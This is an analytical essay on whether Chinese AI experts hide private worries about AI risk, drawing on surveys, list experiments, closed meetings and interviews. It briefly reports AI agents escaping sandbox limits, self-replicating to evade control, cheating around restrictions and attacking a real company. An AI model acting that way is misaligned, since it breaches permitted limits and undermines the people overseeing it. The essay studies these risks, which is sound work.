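In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy told AFP that China and the United States were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks", and that this made cooperation more urgent. He added that China worried that "security" might become a tool for restricting its technology. Sun neither attacked Amodei nor endorsed a slowdown. He may have been more diplomatic than the experts in the Global Times because he was speaking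 to a foreign news agency a few days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump.

In the same report, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that Beijing treats AI as a very useful technology that regulation can manage, like electricity or the car, and not as "a 'god-in-a-box'". On this view, most Chinese officials have no fear of extinction to hide. But Tse also said that recent jumps in capability, serious incidents and the automation of AI research had made AI a higher priority for them.

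### Washington refused as well

American leaders rejected the slowdown just as quickly. On 13 September, a day before Guo spoke, Trump played down the calls for government action and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

A government can therefore refuse to slow down without being a one-party state. The two countries differed in who contradicted the government. Musk and Sam Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei, so Trump was at odds with the heads of three leading American AI companies and many of their employees. In the Chinese reporting, no company head or scientist contradicted the foreign ministry. Some of this agreement is probably real, since Sheehan and Zhuang found little support for a slowdown. American executives also had less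 to fear from disagreeing, because they might lose influence in Washington but did not need a permit to travel abroad.

### The Trump–Xi meeting

Diplomacy between China and the United States continued after the rebuke. The two countries had launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it, according to Concordia AI. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance on 24 September, ten days after Guo's briefing. By mid-October, Concordia AI was discussing in its newsletter what would come next for the talks after the summit.

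Before the meeting, AFP mentioned two possible forms of cooperation: shared safety tests for AI models and alert systems for emergencies. Either would suit both leaders better than a slowdown, because neither country would have to give up anything it was building. If a Chinese model broke into American computers, a channel for reporting incidents could stop the Americans from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xi has endorsed human control of AI since 2023, so he could present such a channel as a way to carry out his own policy, and a Chinese scientist could safely praise it.

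The same scientist would find it much harder to ask Trump and Xi to agree to slow AI development. Trump said of America's lead over China, "frankly I want to keep it that way." A Chinese expert who proposed a slowdown that week would have been asking Xi for a concession that Trump had already refused to make.

### Agreeing with Amodei after 14 September

After the essay, a Chinese scientist who asked for a slowdown would have seemed to side with an American executive who had openly proposed widening the US lead. Asking was therefore riskier in late September than in August, so Chinese silence about a slowdown after 14 September is weaker evidence of indifference than silence before that date.

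Talking about AI's dangers remained as acceptable as before, even in the commentary that attacked Amodei. A Chinese expert who wanted a slowdown could still have argued that America should lift its chip controls and that both countries should then slow down. This would put the blame on Washington first and meet the Global Times' objection to pacing without China. If a prominent scientist published this argument in Chinese and nothing happened, the limit would appear to be on accepting containment, whereas removal by censors would suggest that the limit was on calling for a slowdown at all. None of the ten experts in the Global Times made this argument, perhaps because the newspaper would not have printed it or because they agreed with Ma that no company would ever really slow down.

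## What do Chinese experts say in confidence?

In confidence, Chinese experts mostly tell foreigners about the same worries they voice in public, about misbehaving agents and hackers with powerful models. Reports of anything bolder are rare, and they conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang heard some influential policy experts say they were interested in slowing down, while Graylin's contacts told him that regulators cared mainly about security and controlling information.

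The value of a confidential remark depends on who else could hear it and who passed it on. Scientists answering an anonymous questionnaire have little reason to tailor their answers to an audience. At a closed meeting, their colleagues are listening, and after an interview, a journalist decides which remarks to repeat.

### Closed meetings in Geneva

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller AI company, secretly met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore summarised its report in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The phrase "Chinese companies" is misleading, because the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. According to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, ByteDance, Tencent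 and Baidu did not take part, and a mediation group that specialises in conflict regions led the talks.

Participants told the Financial Times that they had discussed the technology's dangers and wanted to encourage investment in safety research. Their ultimate aim was to find a scientific way to build more sophisticated AI safely. A Chinese official could accept all of that, since nobody was proposing to build less AI. The Italian summary attributes no remark to a Chinese expert, so readers have only an outline of the discussions, and it comes from people who probably wanted the talks to look worthwhile.

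A participant who would not be named said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. So the Chinese government knew about the meetings even though the press didn't, and an expert from a state institution could expect questions afterwards. Still, someone who talks about AI risk only to impress the public gains nothing from a meeting that the public isn't supposed to hear about. But the Chinese participants may have gone for the contacts, or because their institutions sent them.

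The two governments held a separate, official meeting in Geneva in 2024. Scott Singer, who convenes unofficial dialogues between the countries, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign-policy specialists. He thinks the meeting achieved little. It also can't have revealed much about what Chinese engineers fear.

### What visitors hear

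Will Knight, a senior writer at the American magazine WIRED, visited China in June 2026 and described the trip on a WIRED podcast later that summer. He attended a conference in Beijing, run by one of the city's AI laboratories, where safety was "a really big theme". Safety also came up often on his visits to laboratories and companies. Researchers feared that hackers would misuse agents or that agents would run amok. Some brought up financial trading, where fast and opaque AI systems could cause a sudden crash. Knight thought accidents like these were more of a concern than AI taking over.

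He met a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies whether AI agents will copy themselves to other machines, look for resources and adapt to escape control. They do so with "a little bit of nudging". The professor wanted to work with American researchers on preventing this. A cybersecurity researcher, possibly the same man, complained that American restrictions made such work impossible.

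Knight didn't name any of the Chinese researchers whose worries he described. His named source was an American, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said almost everyone in AI could agree that the field doesn't need a "Chernobyl moment". The Chinese researchers presumably knew that Knight was a journalist, so their remarks are closer to anonymous public statements than to confidences. The remarks also match what Chinese scientists and regulators were publishing at the time.

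One exchange on the podcast might suggest more. The host asked whether cooperation could mean agreements like those American researchers had requested, with governments setting the pace of AI development. Knight replied that many researchers were hoping for "some sort of agreement", then talked about lines of communication for use after an accident. He didn't say whether these researchers were Chinese, or whether the agreement they wanted would limit the pace of AI development.

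In September 2025, people inside China's policy process told an analyst who asked about AI safety that it was on the agenda, but "we don't know what we think about it" yet, as he recounted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* This is second-hand, and the people are anonymous, but it's hard to see whom the answer would have pleased. Someone trying to impress a foreigner would have expressed concern, and a loyal official could have recited the formula about development and security.

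The answer also raises the possibility that some of the people whose real opinion foreigners are trying to discover may not have formed one. Kuran's model leaves this out because it assumes that everyone has a private view, which they then reveal or hide. By 2026 the analyst thought the system was starting to work out its position. Anthropic's Mythos model had come out by then, and China had set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

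### Why visitors may be misled

In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a visitor warns that people at each laboratory were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". Some technicians were keen to exchange technical knowledge with the group. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, then claimed that the trip had proved to foreign experts that China could innovate. It quoted an anonymous person the group had met as saying that "our experience in technical practice is ahead of these visiting scholars".

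That remark, though not about AI risk, shows how much the listener can affect what people say. A foreigner known to worry about extinction will tend to meet Chinese researchers who share the worry, and perhaps others who say what they think their guest wants to hear. Safety researchers would then overestimate how worried Chinese experts are. Visitors who come to talk about business could underestimate it.

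Officials can also learn what is said in private meetings. Chinese AI experts who travelled to the United States in 2025 had to report whom they had met, so they could expect to describe any private meeting there to an official later. Members of a delegation can also report on one another. Conversations between two people who have known each other for years are probably the most candid, but outsiders can't check later accounts of them.

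Some Chinese participants are frank about these gatherings in print. Dong, the Tsinghua researcher who wrote about AI risk in China Daily, described scientists and policymakers who "nodded gravely" in Shanghai in July 2025 while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival. In her account, people at such conferences sign declarations and then watch the world return to competition as soon as the panels end. She published this under her own name in a state newspaper, and she is at least as sceptical about displays of concern as any of Knight's unnamed sources.

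### Anonymous interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. The interviewers removed names and employers from the transcripts and let participants skip questions and review their quotations before publication, which gave participants better protection than a journalist or a conference can. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

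The sample is a poor guide to China. The team invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. It had found those 25 through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts. The study's definition of a frontier AI company covers only five firms, all American. The section on cultural differences refers to participants who knew Chinese research communities, but it quotes only one of them on the subject, a professor from China.

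The professor had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo. "Even in China, people don't think it's possible," the professor said, adding that they think it is years away. The professor thought Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The professor took the idea more seriously, and expected companies to "try to remove the humans, by all means" from AI research once humans were slowing it down.

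The professor spoke in confidence, but was describing disbelief that people had posted publicly on a censored platform, and nothing shows that those people were AI experts. If the professor described them accurately, though, they were disagreeing with someone who had already raised the subject, so they had no need to hide an interest in it. Some or all of them probably just found the idea far-fetched.

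Disbelief and caution also appeared in countries without Communist rule. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain. A scientist at an American AI company said that in universities "you can't talk about this", or people would "lose funding or something", a remark that a foreign visitor would probably attribute to Party pressure if they heard it in Beijing.

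### What people told surveys

In the week after the pause letter of March 2023, two research centres run by Yi Zeng, who had signed the letter, surveyed people across China about it. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people to an anonymous online questionnaire. The main question was whether they supported pausing, for at least six months, the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

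| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supported the pause | 27.4% |
| Wanted a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.7% |
| Did not support a pause | 30.6% |
| Did not believe a pause would be effective | 29.5% |

People who worked on large models, who had the most to lose from the pause, were less keen on it. Even so, more than 24 percent of them supported it, while about 46 percent opposed it. The percentages fit a group as small as 70, in which case about 17 people were in favour. In written comments, some supporters mentioned threats to human existence and even the destruction of the world, while some opponents thought that calling for a pause was "just a show".

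A quarter of these practitioners therefore privately supported something that very few Chinese AI researchers have publicly requested. Fear of speaking publicly doesn't explain the whole difference. In April 2023 no Chinese company had a model as powerful as GPT-4, so the pause would have affected American companies, and a Chinese engineer could support it without asking a Chinese employer to stop anything. Supporters weren't necessarily frightened of AI either. Thirty-three percent of respondents wanted some kind of pause and 86 percent expected large models to affect society positively, so at least 19 percent held both views.

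Zeng's team also doesn't explain how it recruited people for the survey, and those who wanted a pause may have been more eager to answer. The report attributes one opinion to 0.15 percent of participants, which would be less than one person.

Almost 91 percent of respondents supported compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society. That result is less informative than the split over a pause, because regulation was already government policy. China Leadership Monitor has cautioned that some Chinese citizens may treat surveys as tests with right and wrong answers. Such respondents would have known the expected answer on regulation, but in the week after the letter there was no official position on whether to pause work on GPT-4's successors.

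A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, many of whom may go on to influential jobs. Their survey was less anonymous, because the students gave their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Only 17 percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide six-month pause, and 43 percent opposed it.

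Most of the 64 percent probably meant what they said and were not playing down their worries out of fear. When Corvino and Li asked students which AI risk concerned them most, the largest group, 27 percent, chose surveillance or loss of privacy, a subject on which censors have repeatedly silenced Lao Dongyan. Students who were willing to name that risk with their WeChat IDs on file had little reason to hide a fear of rogue AI.

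International surveys of AI researchers are weaker evidence about China than their size suggests. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent with a first degree from Asia put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Researchers educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the rest did.

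These numbers make it harder to argue that Asian researchers care less about extinction because of their culture or training. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and a Tsinghua graduate who works in California counts as Asian. The survey is also out of date, because AI has advanced much faster since 2023 than most respondents expected.

### How a list experiment works

None of these surveys can show how many people lied. Political scientists can estimate that with a list experiment, in which respondents never reveal their answer to the sensitive question.

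Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 Chinese AI engineers into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I work best in the morning", and each engineer reports only how many they agree with. The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "China should slow down its AI development." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7, the difference of 0.3 comes from the fourth statement, so about 30 percent of the engineers want a slowdown. If only 10 percent say so when asked directly, another 20 percent seem to be hiding it.

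An engineer who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the slowdown is one of the two statements they agree with. Answering "four" would reveal that they support it, so researchers pick harmless statements that few people would agree with all at once.

A list experiment needs many respondents. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.85 in individual answers, the margin of error in this example is 1.96 × √(0.85²/500 + 0.85²/500), or about 11 percentage points. With 50 people in each group it would be about 33 points, and the estimate of 30 percent would be almost useless. The method could therefore measure opinion among China's many AI engineers, but not among the few dozen senior scientists whose views interest foreign governments most.

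Three political scientists used list experiments in June and November 2020 to measure support for the Chinese government. Each of their two online surveys had about 2,000 respondents, chosen to match the census in age, gender, income and province. The team asked everyone the sensitive questions directly, then repeated them in the list format.

| View | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
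| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| Would not protest, out of fear | 8% of those unwilling to protest | Nearly 40% of everyone |

The political scientists put the average overstatement of support at 28.5 percentage points in one part of their paper and 25.5 in another. They think the true figure may be higher, because people who worry about online surveillance might not trust a list experiment either.

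Research in Russia suggests that the true figure could also be lower. Researchers there tested the list experiment by asking about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, 60 percent of respondents supported Castro when asked directly, but the list experiment put his support nine points lower. Russians had no reason to hide their views of Castro, so the method itself had produced the gap. Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues concluded in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that the same flaw probably affected later estimates in which Vladimir Putin looked 10 to 20 points less popular than in opinion polls. If the method also underestimated support in China by nine points, the average overstatement would fall from 28.5 points to about 20. Other list experiments in China have found smaller gaps in trust in government,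 of 5 to 14 points, and one found no concealment.

### Would the same gap appear for AI?

Nobody is known to have run a list experiment on AI risk in China. The 28-point gap found for the Party can't be used to adjust the result of Zeng's survey, in which 86 percent of people expected large models to be good for society.

Lack of support for Xi is among the most dangerous opinions a Chinese citizen can express. Xi himself has expressed the fear that AI might escape human control, so people have much less reason to hide it. Wanting to slow China's AI industry is more sensitive than that fear, but still much safer to express than opposition to Xi. The gap between what people say about a slowdown in public and in confidence could fall anywhere between the gaps for the other two opinions.

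When surveys ask about support for the Party, respondents know which answer is rewarded, so nearly all who lie overstate their support. On AI, some scientists may hide their worry while others exaggerate it to win grants or foreign invitations. Suppose that 15 percent of researchers conceal a fear of extinction and another 15 percent profess one they don't have. A list experiment would then find the same share of worried researchers as a direct question, and a careless reader would conclude that everyone had answered honestly.

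AI experts also differ from the general population. In the 2020 list experiments, support for the government was 10 to 20 points higher among university graduates than among people who had left school early, and about 10 points higher among Party members than among non-members. Many AI scientists are both graduates and Party members, so they may have less disagreement with official policy to hide.

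Experts have more to lose, however. Respondents in 2020 answered the "direct" questions on an anonymous online form, whereas a professor who talks to a newspaper gives a name and an employer. The gap between what that professor says in public and believes in private might therefore be larger than the gap between answers to two kinds of anonymous survey.

### One person's public and private words

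No published source compares what a Chinese expert says about AI risk in confidence with what the same person says in public. Knight and the ChinaTalk analyst did not name the people they spoke to, so nobody else can look up what those people have published. Zeng's survey contains no names.

The closest example of someone whose public and private statements can be compared is the professor in Field and colleagues' study, who talked about an intelligence explosion in a confidential interview and, by the professor's own account, on Weibo too. But the study doesn't include the posts, and the professor may have worded them more cautiously than the interview.

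The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in May 2026 is the other source that comes close to showing what Chinese experts say in confidence, since it records a named founder speaking privately. But Liang was talking about building human-level AI, not its dangers, and a founder wants to impress investors.

A proper comparison of scientists' private and public statements would be difficult to publish safely. If a researcher printed a scientist's private remarks next to their speeches, anyone could identify the scientist from the speeches. The researcher could instead interview 40 scientists who have spoken publicly about AI risk and publish only how many were more worried in private and how many were less. Those counts would separate scientists who hide their worry from those who exaggerate it in public, which a list experiment can't do. But if the total showed that all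 40 were hiding a wish for a slowdown, officials who worked out who had taken part would know this about every one of them.

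## Is the quiet better explained by something other than politics?

Much of the quiet is probably better explained by something other than politics. Chinese experts may say little about an AI disaster because they don't expect one, because American laboratories encounter the dangers first, or because their own work is about selling useful products. They may also describe the same dangers in words that foreigners don't recognise. These reasons explain fairly well why company staff seldom mention extinction. They explain less well why almost nobody asks for a slowdown, and some of them depend partly on politics.

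### Real optimism

Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, is right that the public mood in China is hopeful about AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also told a conference that nobody in China talks about AI doom, which is false, because Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng have done so for years.

The main evidence is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. In China, 69 percent said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States and 42 percent overall. Only Nigeria had a higher share, at 74 percent. Just 10 percent of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, according to KPMG's summary for China.

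Many people in China have good reason to expect new technology to help them. The New York Times reports that the grandmother of Afra Wang, a technology writer, once walked five hours for a clock so that her children wouldn't be late for school. She now shops on her phone while delivery drones fly over her apartment. Brian Tse of Concordia AI gave a similar account of his parents in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. They were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, and China's output per person has since grown more than 140-fold. People with that experience could be sincerely relaxed about AI.

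The usual reply is that censors helped create this optimism, as they may have done for the grocer in Wuhan who trusted driverless taxis. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful. In the KPMG survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43 percent across all countries.

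Censorship can't be the whole explanation, though. About 51 percent of Chinese respondents said they had experienced or seen bad results from AI, compared with 43 percent across all countries. Their most common complaint was inaccurate output. Nigerians were even more hopeful than Chinese respondents, and Nigeria has nothing like China's system of censorship. Half of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced ones. China is still about 19 points above the average for emerging economies, and censorship might account for some of that.

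A bigger problem is that the survey hardly covers catastrophic risk. Its list of 13 possible harms ranged from hacking to environmental damage but left out extinction and AI that escapes human control. Each respondent also had one subject in mind, such as chatbots, medical AI, hiring software or AI in general, so someone who wanted AI to help doctors could still be afraid of superintelligence.

Tse mentions another survey that comes closer. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the Chinese public said that human-level AI might threaten human existence but that developers should build it anyway, because the risks were largely controllable. People who believe this have no reason to campaign against AI. Their view is also very close to Xi's position, so some respondents may have been repeating what they had heard.

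Both surveys were of the public. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those educated in Asia were, if anything, more worried about extinction than those educated in the West, which is a reason not to assume that Chinese scientists are as optimistic as the public.

### A later position in the technology

Five days after Dario Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he answered that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and so they may see risks that developers in China cannot. He said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks", while balancing development against risk.

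There is good evidence that China is behind. Practitioners told Graylin or a co-author that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. In January 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed" (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). He had just taken his company public, so he had little to gain by admitting this. The Wall Street Journal quoted Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that "people at U.S. labs may see more dangerous things". *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) presents her remark as independent support for Xu's premise.

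Xu doesn't seem to have tailored his answer to foreigners. Huawei published the exchange in Chinese on 5 October, and in IT之家's version he makes the same argument and also wants developers to speed up. The answer does suit his company, which is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment. But Huawei wasn't short of customers, since he said on the same day that it couldn't make enough of the equipment to meet demand.

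Even if Xu is right that Chinese developers can't feel the risks yet, they can learn about them without building faster, by reading about what happened in America. Those events evidently informed the 2026 safety framework. Chinese models have also misbehaved. According to the American company Frontier Security, cited by Thorbecke, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Xu could reply that this happened in a test, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. An engineer who has watched an agent break into someone else's computers will probably be more frightened than one who has only read about it.

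The timing of American warnings is a problem for Xu's explanation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4. Chinese companies passed that level long ago. If weaker models were the only reason for their silence, their leaders should now be at least as willing to sign such a statement as the Americans were in 2023. Apart from Zhipu's chief executive, no head of a leading Chinese developer is known to have signed anything comparable.

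Xu's explanation works better for the lack of calls for a slowdown. Amodei came to support a slowdown only after AI had begun to speed up its own development. A Chinese chief executive whose models are some months behind may not have reached that point.

### A focus on applications

Chinese companies might also say little about superintelligence because they rarely think about it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, compared American and Chinese approaches to AI when he met winners of an international programming contest in November 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI*, he thinks Americans pursue human-level AI by asking what a human is and where society is going, while China is more interested in using AI to get things done, for example in mines and cement works.

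What Graylin heard in Shanghai in July 2026 fits this explanation. Chinese laboratories define human-level AI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one of several long-term goals. People who think of AI this way will naturally worry about unemployment first, as DeepSeek's Chen Deli did in Wuzhen. Graylin also found that laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

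Some companies are more ambitious than this suggests. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that human-level AI "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would go on to surpass people and improve itself. According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is also devoted to building human-level AI. The leaders of both companies have still said very little about the dangers, so a lack of ambition does not seem to explain the silence.

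Zhipu fits the explanation better. The company openly pursues human-level AI, and its chief executive signed the Beijing statement against AI that improves itself autonomously. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tang called self-improving AI a critical path to human-level AI and said it would also create new risks for human oversight.

The focus on applications also has political causes. Xi has told the industry to "prioritize practical application", and the AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption. A company that talks about using AI in hospitals and factories pleases both its customers and the government. Its staff may be sincere, but they work on what the state rewards and might worry about other things if the rewards were different.

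### A different vocabulary

Foreigners searching for the wrong words may overlook what Chinese researchers say. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues this about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which may accelerate progress. American laboratories mostly expect AI to do this through software, by writing code and doing research to build its successor. Many Chinese researchers imagine a slower process in which a robot acts in the physical world, observes the result and updates its model. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, described building a brain first and then giving it hands and feet.

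Chinese laboratories also do work that resembles American work on recursive self-improvement, but under other names. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The system also discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进), so a search for that term would have missed both.

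The same can happen with safety. DeepSeek's engineers described agents that cheated and tried to get around restrictions, but presented this as a problem of running a training platform. An American laboratory might have published the same findings as research on loss of control. Researchers who don't think of their own project as recursive self-improvement may also not connect it with the warnings they read about it.

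Qian doubts that Chinese laboratories are deliberately hiding their ambitions, because automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about human-level AI. But she also describes scientists at state-backed laboratories who justify their research on human-level AI by presenting it as part of AI Plus, wording that officials like. This wording obscures the scientists' ambition, but she gives no example of a scientist using it to obscure fear.

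Differences in vocabulary can also make China look more worried than it is. The Carnegie Endowment notes that leaders talked for years about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, but the context suggested they meant national security and state control. Rebecca Arcesati raises a similar doubt about Xi's use of "loss of control" in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she writes that it isn't clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI system's goals match people's) the way foreign safety researchers do.

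Qian's explanation has weakened as Chinese researchers have adopted the international term. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). According to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese and American laboratory leaders now use the same term for the same danger, so translation doesn't explain why only the Americans are known to have asked for a slower pace.

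### Worry as a display for foreigners

Some foreigners suspect that Chinese institutions talk about AI risk mainly to impress them. Institutions can talk about a risk without acting on it, so it helps to look at what they have done.

Company promises look bad by this test. The commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely follow a set that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul. In July 2025 companies renewed them under the name of CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

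Foreign companies' record on the Seoul commitments was patchy too, so broken promises don't show that Chinese companies are especially insincere. A shortage of computing power may also be a reason. Several people in the industry told Graylin that laboratories without enough of it are more likely to skimp on safety testing. These people want the United States to sell China more chips, so they have an interest in saying this, but testing does take up chips that a company could use for training.

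The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. The two organisations then applied it to Chinese and foreign models using Inspect, software that Britain's AI safety institute developed for such tests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark remarked on how closely the work resembled British and American evaluations. Researchers in China had previously done little work on strategic deception by AI, or on whether models could help people make biological and chemical weapons.

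A laboratory that only wanted to impress foreigners could have published the framework and skipped the tests. Yi Zeng's group in Beijing has also built ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks. This work takes money and skilled staff, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech. But little public evidence suggests that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a product, so the scientists could be serious about the risks and still have no influence over the companies.

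Spending would be a better measure, but Chinese developers don't seem to publish the share of their research budgets that goes to safety, so nobody can compare it with the one-third that the Oxford statement demanded. Tse says Concordia AI counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety. That count shows that some money is going into the research, but not how much companies spend.

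If companies did publish their spending, the share would be more informative than the total. In an invented example, an American company with 100,000 chips uses 2 percent of them for safety research, and a Chinese company with 10,000 uses 5 percent. The American company uses more chips for safety, 2,000 compared with 500, but the Chinese company gives safety a higher priority.

### Observations that would tell them apart

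All of these explanations could be partly true, and they overlap. An engineer might be optimistic, busy with applications and careful about politics. But each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Political caution | The same people are more worried in private than in public | Scientists who stayed quiet give detailed warnings once a Party text has raised the danger |
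| Real optimism | Experts are just as relaxed in private | Anonymous surveys find little fear, even among people who know about accidents that censors covered up |
| Later position | Worry depends on how capable a laboratory's own models are | Staff who train China's strongest models are more worried than other engineers |
| Focus on applications | Worry depends on a company's ambitions | Companies begin to discuss catastrophe after they adopt superintelligence as a goal |
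| Different vocabulary | People already express their worry openly, in unfamiliar words | Experts who read whole Chinese texts find much more concern than a search for standard terms does |
| Display for foreigners | Warnings lead to little action, and foreigners hear most of them | Institutions drop their safety work when foreign interest fades |

A serious accident involving a Chinese model would help distinguish between several of these explanations. If Xu is right, the engineers who saw it would become alarmed, as Amodei did. If the engineers are optimists, they would treat it as a fault to repair. If politics is the main cause of the quiet, they would be alarmed in private while censors removed news of the accident, as they did with some self-driving crashes.

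The Party may already have begun a test of the political explanation. In mid-November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning was published in Chinese for Party members, so it is unlikely to have been meant only for foreigners, although it came out a few days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen.

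If scientists kept quiet about extinction because they were afraid to raise it before the Party did, more of them should speak up in the months after the Qiushi article. Some will only repeat the article, so the best evidence of that fear would be warnings that go beyond it, such as a description of how a particular Chinese model might escape control. If few scientists add anything, optimism or other priorities would look like a more likely explanation for their silence. The article doesn't call for a slowdown, so we could learn much less from continued silence on that subject.

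### How much silence proves

The value of silence as evidence depends on how often worried people speak. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Suppose a foreign official starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a particular Chinese scientist is worried about an AI catastrophe, and then sees how the scientist behaves. Let *a* be the share of worried scientists who would behave that way, and *b* the share of unworried ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this scientist is worried is now

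0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each row of the table is a separate case:

| What the scientist does | Worried scientists who would | Unworried scientists who would | Chance that this one is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent where speaking is risky | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Stays silent where speaking is safe | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Repeats an approved phrase | 60% | 50% | 55% |
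| Makes a risky statement | 10% | 5% | 67% |

Silence barely changes the official's estimate when speaking is risky, because nearly everyone is silent, but it is fairly good evidence that the scientist isn't worried when speaking is safe. An approved phrase provides little evidence. A risky statement is the most informative, but it raises the estimate only to 67 percent because some unworried people also make such statements, perhaps for attention. If only 1 percent of unworried people did, the estimate would rise to 91 percent.

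This calculation is the same whether worried scientists keep quiet because they fear the Party, ridicule from colleagues or, like the academics described in the confidential interviews, losing their funding.

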